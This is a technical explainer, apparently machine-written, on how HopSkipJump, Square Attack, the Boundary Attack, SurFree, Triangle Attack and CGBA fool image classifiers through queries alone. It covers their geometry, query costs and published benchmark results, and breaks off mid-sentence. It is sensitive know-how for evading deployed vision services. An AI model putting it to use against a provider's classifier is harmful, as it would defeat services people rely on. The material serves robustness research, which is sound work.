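# HopSkipJump, Square Attack and other query-based attacks: how their cost grows with input dimension

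## What an attacker can learn from a classifier's answers

HopSkipJump and Square Attack are two algorithms, both from 2019, for fooling image classifiers, which are programs that name what a picture shows. Each algorithm starts from a picture that the classifier gets right and searches for a nearly identical one that it gets wrong. Both send the classifier altered pictures and use its answers to choose what to send next, without access to its internal workings. An input and the answer it returns make up a *query*, so these are called query-based attacks. Researchers use them to test how easily a classifier fails, and a hostile user could use them against a commercial service whose workings are secret. Attacking a single picture can take from a few hundred queries to more than a million, depending partly on the picture's size.

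### Images as points

To a classifier, an image is a list of *d* numbers, and *d* is the *input dimension*. A colour image of 32×32 pixels has a red, a green and a blue value for each pixel, so *d* = 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072. At 224×224, a common size for ImageNet photographs, *d* is 150,528, 49 times as many. If every value runs from 0 to 1, each possible image is a point in a *d*-dimensional cube. The classifier is a function that maps each point *x* in that cube to a list of scores, one for each class, and its prediction is the class with the highest score.

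The difference between an altered image and the original is the *perturbation*. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) defines an adversarial example as an altered image that the classifier assigns to an incorrect class, whose perturbation is no larger than a fixed *perturbation bound*, ε, and which is still a valid image, with every value between 0 and 1. The bound is a proxy for the requirement that people would hardly notice the change.

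The size of a perturbation depends on how it is measured. The *ℓ2 distance* is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each value. The *ℓ∞ distance* is the largest change to any single value. If an attack shifts every value by 0.01, the ℓ∞ distance is 0.01 whatever the size of the image, but the ℓ2 distance is 0.01 × √*d*, or about 0.55 on the small image and 3.9 on the large one. The same ℓ2 distance is therefore a much fainter change on a large image than on a small one.

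An *untargeted* attack seeks any wrong class, while a *targeted* attack seeks one chosen beforehand. *HopSkipJumpAttack* (Chen, Jordan and Wainwright, 2019) expresses both goals through a single number, *S*. For an untargeted attack, *S* is the highest score among the wrong classes minus the score of the original class. For a targeted attack, it is the score of the chosen class minus the highest score among the others. The attack succeeds when *S* is above zero. The points where *S* equals zero form the *decision boundary*, the surface at which the predicted class changes in the way the attacker wants.

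### Three levels of access

An attacker with full access has the classifier's structure and weights, and can compute the gradient of *S*, which is a list of *d* numbers. Each number is the rate at which *S* changes as one value of the image increases. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list, so the attacker knows which way to change each value.

The next level down is access to scores. Suppose the classifier gives a photograph 0.70 for "cat" and 0.20 for "dog", its runner-up, so *S* is −0.50. The attacker makes a small change and the scores become 0.66 and 0.23. The prediction is still "cat", but *S* has risen to −0.43, so the attacker knows the change helped. The attacker could even estimate the gradient this way by nudging one value at a time, which takes *d* + 1 queries, or 3,073 for the small image and 150,529 for the large one.

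With labels only, both of those queries return "cat", so the attacker learns the sign of *S* but not its size. Small changes are informative only close to the boundary, because well inside the "cat" region they all produce the same answer. Label-only attacks therefore usually begin with a large perturbation that already fools the classifier and then shrink it, whereas an attack that reads scores can begin close to the original.

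HopSkipJump is a label-only attack. Square Attack is a *score-based* attack, and cannot run as designed against a service that returns only a label. Mahmood and Rathbun (2021), in *Back in Black*, a survey of 20 attacks, list the two under separate headings for this reason. They still belong in one discussion, because both search by querying and neither uses the classifier's internal gradients. (Square Attack proposes random changes to square patches and keeps those that improve the scores.)

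Attacks that don't use gradients can still work against gradient masking, in which a defence makes a classifier's gradients useless but leaves its weaknesses in place. In *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks*, Brendel, Rauber and Bethge (2017) tested one such defence, defensive distillation, on a classifier of handwritten digits. A simple gradient attack failed outright. Their label-only attack succeeded with perturbations only slightly larger than it needed on the undefended classifier, with a median squared change per value of 0.0042 compared with 0.0036.

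An attacker without access to the target's gradients can also train a *surrogate model*, a classifier that imitates the target, and use its gradients to make images that may fool the target too. This takes data and training effort, and success depends on how similar the two models are.

Many papers use "decision-based" or "hard-label" instead of "label-only". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy of attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025) makes the same distinctions. It separates white-box attacks, which assume full knowledge of the system, from black-box attacks, which it divides into score-based and decision-based, with HopSkipJump among the decision-based. Hamin and colleagues (2026) have since drafted a successor, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026. NIST (2026) describes the draft as focused on attacks on AI agents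 and its terminology as consistent with the literature, which gives no reason to drop the older names for attacks on image classifiers.

### Why queries are the cost

Queries run quickly on the attacker's own machine. Maho, Furon and Le Merrer's *SurFree*, a paper on a rival label-only attack, reports that 1,000 queries of HopSkipJump against a mid-sized network took 4.1 seconds. When the classifier is somebody else's service, the provider may charge for every request and limit the rate. When Chen and colleagues wrote, Google's image-recognition service allowed 1,800 requests a minute. A provider that watches for long runs of near-identical images can also treat them as fraud and block the sender. Counting queries is also convenient for researchers because the count does not depend on how well the code is written.

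A query count means little, however, without a success rate and a perturbation bound. The *query budget* is the maximum number of queries an attack may make for one image, and the *success rate* is the share of images for which it finds an adversarial example within the perturbation bound using that budget. The success rate depends heavily on the bound. When Maho and colleagues gave HopSkipJump 1,000 queries per image on 224×224 photographs, it found adversarial examples within an ℓ2 distance of 30 for 88% of them, within 10 for 23%, and within 5 for 9%.

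HopSkipJump and Square Attack should be compared with care because they solve different problems. HopSkipJump keeps the image on the wrong side of the decision boundary and makes the perturbation as small as it can. Square Attack keeps the perturbation within ε and stops at the first wrong prediction. Andriushchenko and colleagues excluded most distance-minimising attacks from their comparisons because these need significantly more queries. The gap in published query counts is therefore partly due to the difference in task, and not only to HopSkipJump's lack of access to the classifier's scores.

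### Finding the boundary by halving

Labels alone are enough to locate the boundary very precisely, as long as one searches along a line. Take a photograph of a cat and a photograph of a dog, and blend them. At *t* = 0 the blend is pure cat, at *t* = 1 it is pure dog, and at *t* = 0.5 each value is the average of the two. Somewhere in between, the prediction flips. Suppose it does so at *t* = 0.3, which the attacker does not know. *Binary search* always tests the midpoint of the stretch that remains:

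| Query | Blend *t* | Label | The flip lies between |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | dog | 0 and 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.25 | cat | 0.25 and 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.375 | dog | 0.25 and 0.375 |
| 4 | 0.3125 | dog | 0.25 and 0.3125 |
| 5 | 0.28125 | cat | 0.28125 and 0.3125 |

Each query halves the stretch, so after *k* queries its width is 1/2^*k*. Ten queries bring it below a thousandth and twenty below a millionth. Each further binary digit of *t* takes exactly one query. No other choice of test points can guarantee more than one digit per query, because a two-way answer carries at most one bit of information. It splits the remaining possibilities into two groups, and in the worst case the answer leaves the larger one.

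An attacker who sees scores can beat this limit. If *S* rose in a straight line from −0.3 at the cat to 0.7 at the dog, two queries would be enough to calculate that it crosses zero 0.3 of the way along. Real classifiers are not that regular, but even a rough slope gives a better guess than the midpoint.

If the line crosses the boundary several times, binary search finds one of the crossings, but not necessarily the one nearest the original. This weakness matters little in practice.

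The search needs hardly any more queries on a larger image. The line between two images is one-dimensional whatever *d* is, so ten queries give the same precision in *t* at 32×32 and at 224×224. If the attacker wants the same precision in ℓ2 distance, and the two photographs differ by as much per value as before, the line at 224×224 is √49 = 7 times as long as at 32×32, and the search needs three more queries. HopSkipJump also tightens its tolerance as *d* grows, but the number of queries this adds grows only with the logarithm of *d*.

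The point at *t* = 0.3 is a poor adversarial example because it looks like a cat with a faint dog over it. Much closer boundary points usually exist, but they lie in other directions from the original, and there are *d* − 1 independent ways to turn away from the first line. Binary search measures how far the boundary is in a given direction but doesn't show which direction to try next. Finding a better direction can therefore take more queries as the input dimension grows.

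### From watermark detectors to the Boundary Attack

Engineers working on digital watermarks met this problem well before anyone posed it for neural networks. A digital watermark is an invisible mark in an image, and a detector reports whether the mark is there. Someone who experiments with a detector to remove the mark without spoiling the picture is carrying out a label-only attack on a two-class classifier. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, treated a publicly available detector as an oracle that reveals up to one bit about the watermark in each experiment, and proposed a way to reduce this leak by orders of magnitude. *New sensitivity analysis attack* (2005) attributes the vulnerability to the attacker's unlimited access to the detector, and a query budget limits the same kind of access.

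Maho and colleagues trace this literature back to 1997 and find that it contains all the techniques used in today's label-only attacks: binary search to the boundary, estimating the gradient at a point on the boundary, and searching in fewer dimensions. They call HopSkipJump "very similar" to the Blind Newton Sensitivity Attack, a watermark attack from 2006. Chen and colleagues, who developed HopSkipJump, trace it instead to the Boundary Attack and the mathematics of optimising a function without its gradient. The two accounts are compatible because Maho and colleagues describe a resemblance, while Chen and colleagues describe where their ideas came from.

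Research on fooling classifiers developed largely apart from this. NIST dates attacks on linear spam filters to 2004, and effective gradient methods against neural networks, which needed full access to the model, to 2013. Label-only attacks remained limited to simple models or simple data until 2017, when Brendel and colleagues introduced the Boundary Attack. They argued for treating label-only attacks as a separate category because deployed systems rarely reveal scores. The Boundary Attack starts with an image the classifier already gets wrong, such as random noise, and moves towards the original in small random steps without leaving the wrong class.

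The Boundary Attack found perturbations about as small as those of the best gradient attacks, but it needed far more computation. On ResNet-50, a standard network for ImageNet photographs, it used an average of about 1.2 million queries per image over 20 images. DeepFool, a gradient attack, needed 7 forward and 37 backward passes through the same network. At 1,800 requests a minute, 1.2 million queries take about eleven hours. The attack used that many because it ran until it stopped improving, and Brendel and colleagues point out that it needs far fewer to find a perturbation too faint to notice.

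Brendel and colleagues also tried the attack on two commercial Clarifai models, one for brand names and one for celebrities, with images of 100×100 pixels. Clarifai returned confidence scores, but the attack used only the top name. It worked, but these models were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks. Most perturbations were far larger, and some left slightly visible noise.

Query counts then fell quickly. Maho and colleagues estimate that score-based attacks on ImageNet went from hundreds of thousands of queries per image to under a thousand. They put label-only attacks at about a million queries at first, tens of thousands with HopSkipJump, and a few thousand with its first successors. These figures are only orders of magnitude, since they come from papers that used different bounds and networks. Still, at the end of 2020 a label-only attack typically needed around ten times as many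 queries as a score-based one.

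## Walking along the boundary by trial and error

Once a label-only attack has found a point on the decision boundary, it has to find one closer to the original input, and the simplest way is to try random steps. The Boundary Attack tries one small step at a time. Two later attacks, SurFree and Triangle Attack, also choose directions at random but use elementary geometry to make more progress with each one. None of the three uses queries to estimate which way the boundary faces. CGBA (2023) makes this estimate and then searches along the same curve as SurFree, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much the estimate helps.

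### One step of the Boundary Attack

Brendel and colleagues started untargeted attacks by choosing every pixel value at random, and they redrew the values if the classifier returned the original class. They started targeted attacks from any image that the classifier assigned to the chosen class. The attack then repeats two moves.

The sideways move changes the image at random while keeping its distance from the original. The attack draws a random number for each of the image's *d* values and scales this list so that its length is a small fraction of the current distance. It adds the list to the image, then adjusts the result to restore its distance from the original. One query tests the new point. If the classifier returns the original class, the attack discards the move and draws another. If the prediction is still wrong, the attack takes a short step straight towards the original and keeps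 that step only if a second query also returns a wrong class.

Each query therefore shows only whether one candidate is adversarial. The attack uses past answers only to set the length of later steps. Near a flat boundary, about half of all short sideways moves should stay on the adversarial side. If far fewer do, the moves are too long for the boundary to be roughly flat over that distance, so the attack shortens them, and it lengthens them if half or more do. It adjusts the step toward the original image in the same way, based on how often those steps succeed. This step has to shrink as the candidate approaches the original, and the attack has converged when the step's length approaches zero.

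The attack averaged 1.2 million queries on ResNet-50, but most of the visible improvement comes much earlier. In one targeted example, Brendel and colleagues started from a photograph of a Dalmatian and moved towards one of a tiger cat. After about 10,000 queries, a person would see only the cat, while the network still classified the image as a Dalmatian. Other images can take longer. *Guessing Smart* (Brunner, Diehl and colleagues, 2018) tested the same attack on 1,000 targeted ImageNet tasks at 299×299 pixels, with an ℓ2 bound of 25.89. It succeeded on 3% within 1,000 queries, 17% within 5,000 and 33% within 15,000.

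### Why random steps run almost parallel to the boundary

About half of the sideways moves succeed, but each success achieves very little when *d* is large. The squares of the *d* components of a random direction of length 1 add up to 1 and are equal on average, so each square averages 1/*d* and a typical component is about 1/√*d*. This is true along any axis, including the one perpendicular to the boundary. At *d* = 3,072 the perpendicular component is about 0.018, so the direction is about 1 degree from parallel to the boundary. At *d* = 150,528 the component is about 0.0026, and the angle is about 0.15 degrees.

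On the large image, a sideways move of length 1 typically takes the image at most 0.0026 deeper into the wrong class, and the inward step can use up only that margin. This matters less early in the walk, because the line to the original usually meets the boundary at a shallow angle and the image can move a long way inward before it crosses. Near the end, the line meets the boundary at nearly a right angle. An inward step then reduces the margin by about its own length, and sideways moves, which are at right angles to the line, gain even less depth. This fits the gap between the 10,000 queries for a recognisable cat and the million or so for convergence. It also means progress per query falls as *d* grows.

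Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is flat, the distance to it in a random direction is of the order of √*d* times the shortest distance. If the nearest boundary point is 0.5 away, the distance in a random direction is typically about 28 for the small image and 194 for the large one.

Fawzi and colleagues extended this to boundaries with small curvature. At each point on the boundary, they fit the largest possible ball against each side, and they define curvature as the inverse of the smallest ball's radius. For a single random direction, the proof requires this radius to be more than 5*d* times the shortest distance to the boundary, which is very demanding for a large image. But the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and they found that their estimates closely matched measurements on deep networks.

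An attacker can avoid some of the waste by guessing better. In *Guessing Smart*, Brunner and colleagues noted that the Boundary Attack changes each pixel independently, although neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to have similar colours. It also disturbs regions where the current image and the original already agree, and later steps have to undo this. Using smooth noise patterns instead raised success within 15,000 queries from 33% to 57%. Concentrating the changes where the two images differ, without the smooth noise, raised it from 33% to 44%. Combining both ideas raised it to 80%, and adding hints from a surrogate model raised it to 85%. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) attributes the original attack's "extremely low query efficiency" to its blind search.

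### SurFree: a circle in a random plane

The Boundary Attack tries one short step in each random direction before drawing another. SurFree, by Maho and colleagues, instead looks for the best point it can reach using each random direction. It starts from a boundary point at distance *r* from the original and draws a random direction perpendicular to the line between them. That line and the new direction span a plane. If the boundary is flat, it appears in this plane as a straight line through the current point, tilted at an unknown angle.

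The nearest point on that line is the foot of the perpendicular from the original. The attacker can't compute it without knowing the line's tilt, but it must lie on the circle whose diameter runs from the original to the current point, because lines drawn from any point on a circle to the two ends of a diameter meet at a right angle. The attacker therefore only has to search for one number, the angle θ by which to turn away from the current direction. A point on the circle at angle θ is at distance *r* cos θ from the original, so a larger turn always means a smaller perturbation.

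SurFree uses its first queries in each plane to choose which way to turn. With the initial settings, it tests 30 degrees to one side and then the other, repeats this at 20 and 10 degrees, and stops at the first image that the classifier gets wrong. If all six tests fail, it gives up on the plane. Otherwise it refines the angle by binary search, using up to ten more queries. Suppose *r* is 40, both tests at 30 degrees fail, and the first test at 20 degrees succeeds. The distance is now 37.6, and if the search shows that the boundary lies at 25 degrees, it falls to 36.3. Binary search works because, on a flat boundary, a wrong prediction at one angle guarantees a wrong prediction at every smaller angle on the same side.

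Gains from successive planes add up. If the boundary is flat and the directions are perpendicular, the attack reaches the nearest boundary point that any combination of them could reach. Fawzi and colleagues showed that the nearest boundary point within *m* random dimensions is about √(*d*/*m*) times as far away as the nearest one overall. To get within ten times the shortest distance, SurFree would therefore need to search about *d*/100 planes, which is 31 at 32×32 and 1,505 at 224×224. Each plane takes several queries, and SurFree abandons planes that offer only small gains, so these figures are optimistic.

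Maho and colleagues tested SurFree against ResNet-18 on 350 ImageNet photographs at 224×224. It found adversarial images within an ℓ2 distance of 10 from the originals for 44% of the photographs in 500 queries, 57% in 1,000 and 73% in 2,000. HopSkipJump did so for 13%, 23% and 40%. Some of this lead came from SurFree drawing its directions from a restricted set of image frequencies, rather than from its use of circles. HopSkipJump searched all pixel values. When SurFree did too, its mean distance after 1,000 queries rose from 10.2 to 17.2.

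A fairer comparison is with QEBA, a version of HopSkipJump that estimates the boundary's direction from low-frequency probes. SurFree was clearly ahead for the first 750 queries or so, but QEBA overtook it at around 3,750. By 10,000 queries the mean distances were 2.09 for QEBA, 2.72 for SurFree and 3.48 for HopSkipJump. *Black-Box Adversarial Example Attacks on Machine Learning based Election Systems* (2026) still uses SurFree because it performs strongly with few queries.

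### Triangle Attack and the law of sines

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Triangle Attack*, began with the observation that the original, the current image and the next image always form a triangle. Let β be the angle at the original and α the angle at the next image. By the law of sines, the sides of a triangle are proportional to the sines of the angles opposite them, so

new distance = old distance × sin(α + β) / sin α.

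The new distance is smaller than the old one whenever 2α + β exceeds 180 degrees. With α at 90 degrees, the formula reduces to the old distance times cos β, which describes SurFree's circle. Triangle Attack starts with α at 90 degrees and keeps it within 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees) of that value, so its geometry is a slight variation on SurFree's.

It differs more in how it uses queries. In each new plane, it first tests a turn β of about 11 degrees, which would reduce the distance by about 2%. If that fails, it tests the same turn on the other side, and if that fails too, it abandons the plane. A bad plane therefore takes two queries, compared with SurFree's six. After a success, the attack looks for a larger turn by binary search, but only for two rounds. It also adjusts α after each query. A success increases α, which makes the next candidate closer to the original but less likely to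 fool the classifier, and a failure reduces α by a twentieth as much.

Triangle Attack doesn't return to the boundary between steps. When Wang and colleagues added a binary search to bring it back, the success rate fell, because locating the boundary more precisely took queries that could have been used to search new planes.

With 1,000 queries on ResNet-18, Triangle Attack found adversarial versions of 51.5% of 200 images within a root-mean-square change of 0.01 per value, equivalent to an ℓ2 distance of 3.9 at 224×224. SurFree reached 36% and HopSkipJump 12.5%. At a looser bound of 0.05, or 19 in ℓ2 distance, Triangle Attack reached 94%, SurFree 87% and HopSkipJump 51%. On four other networks, Triangle Attack's success rate at the tighter bound ranged from 30% to 44.5%. Wang and colleagues also tested 20 images on a commercial image-recognition service from Tencent. Within 200 queries,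 Triangle Attack met the looser bound on 15 images and SurFree on 12.

At least in this case, the results depended much more on the space Triangle Attack searches than on its triangle geometry. The attack represents the image as a sum of coarse and fine waves and changes only the coarsest 10% of them. When Wang and colleagues ran it on pixel values instead, its success rate on ResNet-18 dropped from 51.5% to 3% at the tighter bound and from 94% to 17.5% at the looser one. HopSkipJump, which also searched pixel values, did far better in the same comparison.

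Triangle Attack also stalls. At the tighter bound, its success rate on ResNet-18 never passed about 60%, even with 10,000 queries. When Wang and colleagues switched to QEBA's direction estimates after the first 2,000 queries, the success rate reached 95% by 7,000, so guessing seems to work well early in an attack but poorly later.

### CGBA: the same circle with an estimated direction

*CGBA* (Reza, Rahmati and colleagues, 2023) kept SurFree's circle but replaced the random direction with an estimate of the *normal*, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. The attack queries slightly disturbed copies of the current boundary point, 30√*t* of them in round *t*. It averages the disturbances, counting those that leave the prediction wrong as positive and the rest as negative. It then searches the plane that contains this estimate and the line to the original image, testing turns of 45, 67.5,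 78.75 degrees and so on towards the estimate until the classifier returns the original class. Finally, it locates the boundary by repeatedly halving the arc between that point and the current image.

Some earlier attacks searched in a straight line from the original along the estimated normal. On a flat boundary this finds the nearest point if the estimate is exact, but any error leads to a more distant point, and the line may miss a narrow adversarial region. A semicircle from the current image to the original must cross the boundary, and every point on it is at least as close to the original as the current image is. On a flat boundary, the crossing is the boundary point nearest the original in the semicircle's plane, even if the estimate is inexact.

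Reza and colleagues compared the attacks on 1,000 untargeted and 1,000 targeted tasks, using ResNet-50 and ImageNet photographs at 224×224. The table gives the median ℓ2 distance at three query budgets. CGBA-H is the second version of their own attack, for strongly curved boundaries.

| Attack | Untargeted, 1,000 | Untargeted, 5,000 | Untargeted, 20,000 | Targeted, 1,000 | Targeted, 5,000 | Targeted, 20,000 |
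|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 13.42 | 3.76 | 1.79 | 64.27 | 34.58 | 7.99 |
| Triangle Attack | 6.26 | 5.39 | 4.73 | – | – | – |
| SurFree | 8.44 | 2.65 | 0.97 | – | – | – |
| CGBA | 6.03 | 1.44 | 0.59 | 78.99 | 41.71 | 5.38 |
| CGBA-H | 5.78 | 1.51 | 0.62 | 56.01 | 21.83 | 4.03 |

CGBA beat SurFree at every query budget, but it searched 9,408 dimensions while SurFree searched 37,632. Reza and colleagues took the result as a refutation of the claim that skipping the estimate saves queries. In a smaller test on 100 images, they gave both attacks the same number of dimensions. CGBA was still ahead after 1,000 queries with 37,632 dimensions, at 7.02 against 8.44. With 84,672 dimensions it was behind at that point, at 10.49 against 8.93, and took the lead only by 2,500 queries. So the estimate does eventually save more queries than it uses, but this seems to take longer when there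 are more dimensions to search.

### When the boundary bends

SurFree and CGBA both find the nearest point in their plane only if the boundary there is straight. Reza and colleagues plotted cross-sections of the boundary for five untargeted and five targeted attacks on ImageNet photographs. The boundary was only slightly curved in the untargeted attacks, but in the targeted ones the chosen class occupied a narrow region with a strongly curved edge. This difference is unsurprising, since an untargeted attack can enter any of 999 wrong classes and a targeted attack only one.

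If the target region is shaped like a tongue whose tip points towards the original, and the current image is on one side of it, CGBA's semicircle passes through the tongue and comes out on the other side. CGBA takes that exit as its next boundary point, although the tip lies between the two sides and is closer to the original. CGBA-H fixes this by trying a turn of half the angle to the estimated normal, then a quarter, and so on, until it finds a point inside the tongue. It then runs a binary search from that point straight towards the original and meets the boundary nearer the tip.

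This nearly halved the median distance in targeted attacks at 5,000 queries, from 41.71 to 21.83. The first version was worse than HopSkipJump at 5,000 queries and matched it only at around 10,000. Reza and colleagues suggest that the boundary looks flatter from the original as the attack gets closer to it, which makes sense because a bend of a given radius matters less over a shorter distance.

The direction in which the boundary curves also matters. *Finding Optimal Tangent Points for Reducing Distortions of Hard-label Attacks* (2021) refines HopSkipJump in a different way, by searching along a tangent line. This search fails if the boundary curves strongly in one direction, but if it curves the other way, the tangent still gives a better point than HopSkipJump's own update.

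Sun (2025), in *Curvature Dynamic Black-box Attack*, measured how sharply the boundary bends by fitting circles through successive boundary points found by CGBA. On ImageNet, at ℓ2 distances of 30 to 40 from the original image, the typical radius was about a twenty-fifth of the distance for targeted attacks and 2.4 times the distance for untargeted ones. On CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32, at distances of 3 to 4, it was about a third of the distance for targeted attacks and 2.3 times the distance for untargeted ones.

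Untargeted boundaries curved about equally at both image sizes, while targeted boundaries curved far more on ImageNet. Input dimension may not be what caused the targeted result, because ImageNet also has 1,000 classes and CIFAR-10 has only ten. Reza and colleagues use the number of classes to explain why target regions are wider on CIFAR-10. The measurements also depend somewhat on the method, since the estimated curvature fell when Sun used more probes to choose the plane.

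Curvature alone does not predict how quickly an attack works. Untargeted attacks face flatter boundaries than targeted ones and are faster, but networks trained to resist attacks also have flatter boundaries than ordinary networks and are harder to fool. Correcting for curvature more precisely also helped little. Sun's attack, which searches along a curve adapted to the boundary's bend, reached a mean distance of 62.8 after 1,000 targeted queries, compared with 63.9 for CGBA-H. The starting point made a bigger difference. Reza and colleagues found that trying 50 images of the target class instead of one cut the initial distance from about 85 to below 55 and used about 110 extra queries.

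A bent boundary can also have several points that are closer to the original than the boundary points around them, and an attack that accepts only improvements may get stuck at one of them. Ten runs of the Boundary Attack on the same photograph ended at two different places, though at similar distances from the original. *BOSH* (2019) reports a wider spread for Sign-OPT, another label-only attack, with final distances from 1.36 to 1.55 across about 400 random starts on a handwritten digit. *BOSH* attributes this to updating only on the boundary, whereas attacks with access to gradients can also move through the regions on either side.

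## How HopSkipJump works

HopSkipJump, which Chen and colleagues first called Boundary Attack++, also moves along the decision boundary, but it uses most of its queries to estimate the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Mahmood and Rathbun date qFool, a label-only attack with a very similar estimate, to 26 March 2019 and HopSkipJump to 3 April. In untargeted attacks, qFool searches in a straight line from the original input along the estimated direction. HopSkipJump takes a limited step from the boundary point it has reached, returns to the boundary and estimates the direction again.

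### One iteration

Let *x*₀ be the original image and φ(*x*) the answer to a query, with φ(*x*) = +1 if *x* fools the classifier in the way the attacker wants and −1 if it does not. Each iteration starts from an image that fools the classifier. The attack runs a binary search on the line between this image and *x*₀, and keeps the point *x* closest to *x*₀ that it has found to still fool the classifier. This point lies just across the decision boundary from *x*₀.

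The attack then draws *B* random directions *u*₁, …, *u*_B, each of length 1, and queries the images *x* + δ*u*_b. These queries are the probes, and δ is their distance from *x*. The simplest estimate of the normal multiplies each direction by its label and takes the average:

simple estimate = (1/*B*) Σ φ(*x* + δ*u*_b) *u*_b

CGBA uses the same average. Near a flat boundary, every term in it points at least slightly towards the wrong class, because directions that lead back to the original class are reversed before averaging. The components along the boundary are random and mostly cancel, while the components across it add up.

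HopSkipJump's own formula first subtracts the mean label, φ̄, from every label:

estimate = (1/(*B* − 1)) Σ (φ(*x* + δ*u*_b) − φ̄) *u*_b

(Mahmood and Rathbun's survey prints the factor as 1/(1 − *B*), which would point the estimate back towards the original class.)

The attack scales the estimate to length 1, which gives a direction *v*, and moves to *x* + ξ*v*. In iteration *t*, the step size ξ starts at the distance between *x* and *x*₀, divided by √*t*. The attack uses one query to check whether the new image still fools the classifier. If it doesn't, the attack halves ξ and checks again until it does. The step usually moves the image further from the original, and the gain comes in the next iteration, when the binary search moves the image back along a new line.

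The version for ℓ∞ distance differs in two ways. It replaces each component of the estimate with its sign, so every value of the image changes by the same amount. Its binary search also caps how far any value may differ from the original, instead of blending the two images, and looks for the lowest cap that keeps the image adversarial.

Chen and colleagues set the remaining quantities by formula:

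| Quantity | ℓ2 version | ℓ∞ version |
|---|---|---|
| Probes in iteration *t*, *B* | 100√*t* | 100√*t* |
| Probe distance, δ | distance/*d* | distance/*d* |
| Initial step size, ξ | distance/√*t* | distance/√*t* |
| Search tolerance, θ | *d*^(−3/2) | *d*^(−2) |

The formula for δ uses the distance just before the binary search. The search stops when the remaining interval is no longer than a fraction θ, the tolerance, of the original line. In the ℓ2 version, θ is about 1/170,000 at 32×32 and 1/58 million at 224×224, so a search takes 18 queries on the smaller image and 26 on the larger one.

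Probes therefore account for most of the queries. On the large image, 1,000 queries allow about five iterations, 5,000 allow about 16 and 20,000 allow about 42. The number of probes grows with √*t* to make later estimates less noisy, so each iteration uses more queries than the one before.

Newer attacks still use this estimate. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Khine, Li and colleagues, 2026) also averages random directions weighted by +1 or −1, but it draws them in a compressed representation of the image and then follows CGBA's semicircle.

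### An example with two values

Suppose an image has only two values, *a* and *b*, and the classifier gets it wrong whenever 3*a* + 4*b* is above 2. The boundary is the line 3*a* + 4*b* = 2. The original image is (0, 0.2), and the nearest point on the boundary is 0.24 away. The attack starts from (1, 0.2), and the attacker doesn't know where the boundary is.

Binary search finds the boundary at (0.4, 0.2), which is 0.4 from the original. The attack then sends four probes at a distance of 0.1 (a radius chosen here for easy arithmetic):

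| Direction *u* | Image queried | 3*a* + 4*b* | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.2) | 2.3 | +1 |
| (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.3) | 2.4 | +1 |
| (−0.6, 0.8) | (0.34, 0.28) | 2.14 | +1 |
| (−0.8, −0.6) | (0.32, 0.14) | 1.52 | −1 |

The true normal is (0.6, 0.8). The simple estimate is (0.3, 0.6), which is 10 degrees off. The mean label is 0.5, so subtracting it changes the weights from +1, +1, +1 and −1 to 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and −1.5. The estimate becomes (0.47, 0.6), which is 1 degree off. An improvement this large is partly luck, but subtracting the mean tends to help whenever the labels are uneven.

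The direction, scaled to length 1, is (0.61, 0.79). In the first iteration the step size equals the distance, 0.4, so the attack moves to (0.65, 0.52). This point is 0.72 from the original and still fools the classifier, so the attack does not halve the step. The next binary search, between this point and the original, finds the boundary at (0.24, 0.32), which reduces the distance from 0.40 to 0.27.

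### How long a step to take

If the boundary is flat and the estimate is good, longer steps are better. In the example, a step half as long would have led to a distance of 0.30, and an extremely long one would have led almost exactly to the minimum of 0.24. But real boundaries curve, and the estimate applies only near *x*. A long step may leave the wrong class or come back to the boundary too far from *x* for the estimate to apply.

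Even the shrinking steps would be enough on a flat boundary if the estimate were exact. Let *A* be the angle between the normal and the line from the original to *x*. One iteration changes it to a new angle *A*′ with

tan *A*′ = sin *A* / (cos *A* + 1/√*t*)

and the distance is the shortest possible distance divided by cos *A*′. An attack that starts from random noise begins with *A* close to 90 degrees. The angle then falls to 45, 27, 17 and 11 degrees in the first four iterations, which leaves the image within 2% of the shortest distance. If HopSkipJump takes many more iterations than this, the reason must be errors in the estimate, bends in the boundary, or both.

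Chen and colleagues' Theorem 1 covers curved boundaries, but it still assumes that the attack has the exact gradient of *S*, the score difference that is zero on the boundary. The gradient must change smoothly from point to point and must not shrink to zero on the boundary. The step size is the distance times *t*^(−*q*), where *q* is strictly between 1/2 and 1. If *r* is the cosine of *A*, the theorem states that

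1 − *r* ≤ *c* *t*^(*q* − 1)

for some constant *c*. So *r* approaches 1, and the line from the original meets the boundary at a right angle. This is true at the nearest boundary point, but also at any point that is merely nearer than its neighbours. The theorem promises only that the attack reaches such a stationary point, and Chen and colleagues suspect that targeted attacks sometimes get stuck at a bad one because they start from an arbitrary image of the target class.

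The attack uses *q* = 1/2, which would give the fastest rate but lies just outside the range the theorem covers. The theorem also counts only iterations and assumes the gradient is available without queries. Its rate does not contain *d*, but the number of queries needed to estimate the gradient well enough may still depend on *d*.

*Sign-OPT* (2019), which introduced the attack of that name, objects that the analysis of HopSkipJump covers bias and variance but not the rate of convergence. This overlooks Theorem 1, but the objection is fair for the attack as people run it, with estimated gradients. *Sign-OPT* also argues that HopSkipJump's estimates vary a lot, so it succeeds sooner but ends with larger perturbations. The evidence for this is weak, because on handwritten digits and CIFAR-10 the two attacks needed similar numbers of queries, and Sign-OPT ended closer to the original image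 only in some cases.

The step size distance/√*t* has better experimental support. On CIFAR-10, Chen and colleagues found that it outperformed steps that shrank faster, steps proportional to the distance, and steps of fixed length. Fixed-length steps did poorly. Trying many step sizes in each iteration and keeping the best used extra queries early on and eventually converged at about the same rate as distance/√*t*.

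### How far out to probe

The probe distance δ must be small enough for the boundary to look flat and large enough for the probes to cross it. Both limits depend on *d*.

Suppose first that *x* is exactly on the boundary. If the boundary is flat, the average over infinitely many probes points exactly along the normal. If it is curved, some probes that lean slightly towards the wrong class end up in the original class, or the reverse, and more probes will not remove the resulting bias. Theorem 2 limits this bias. It assumes that the gradient of *S* changes by at most *L* per unit of distance, and states that

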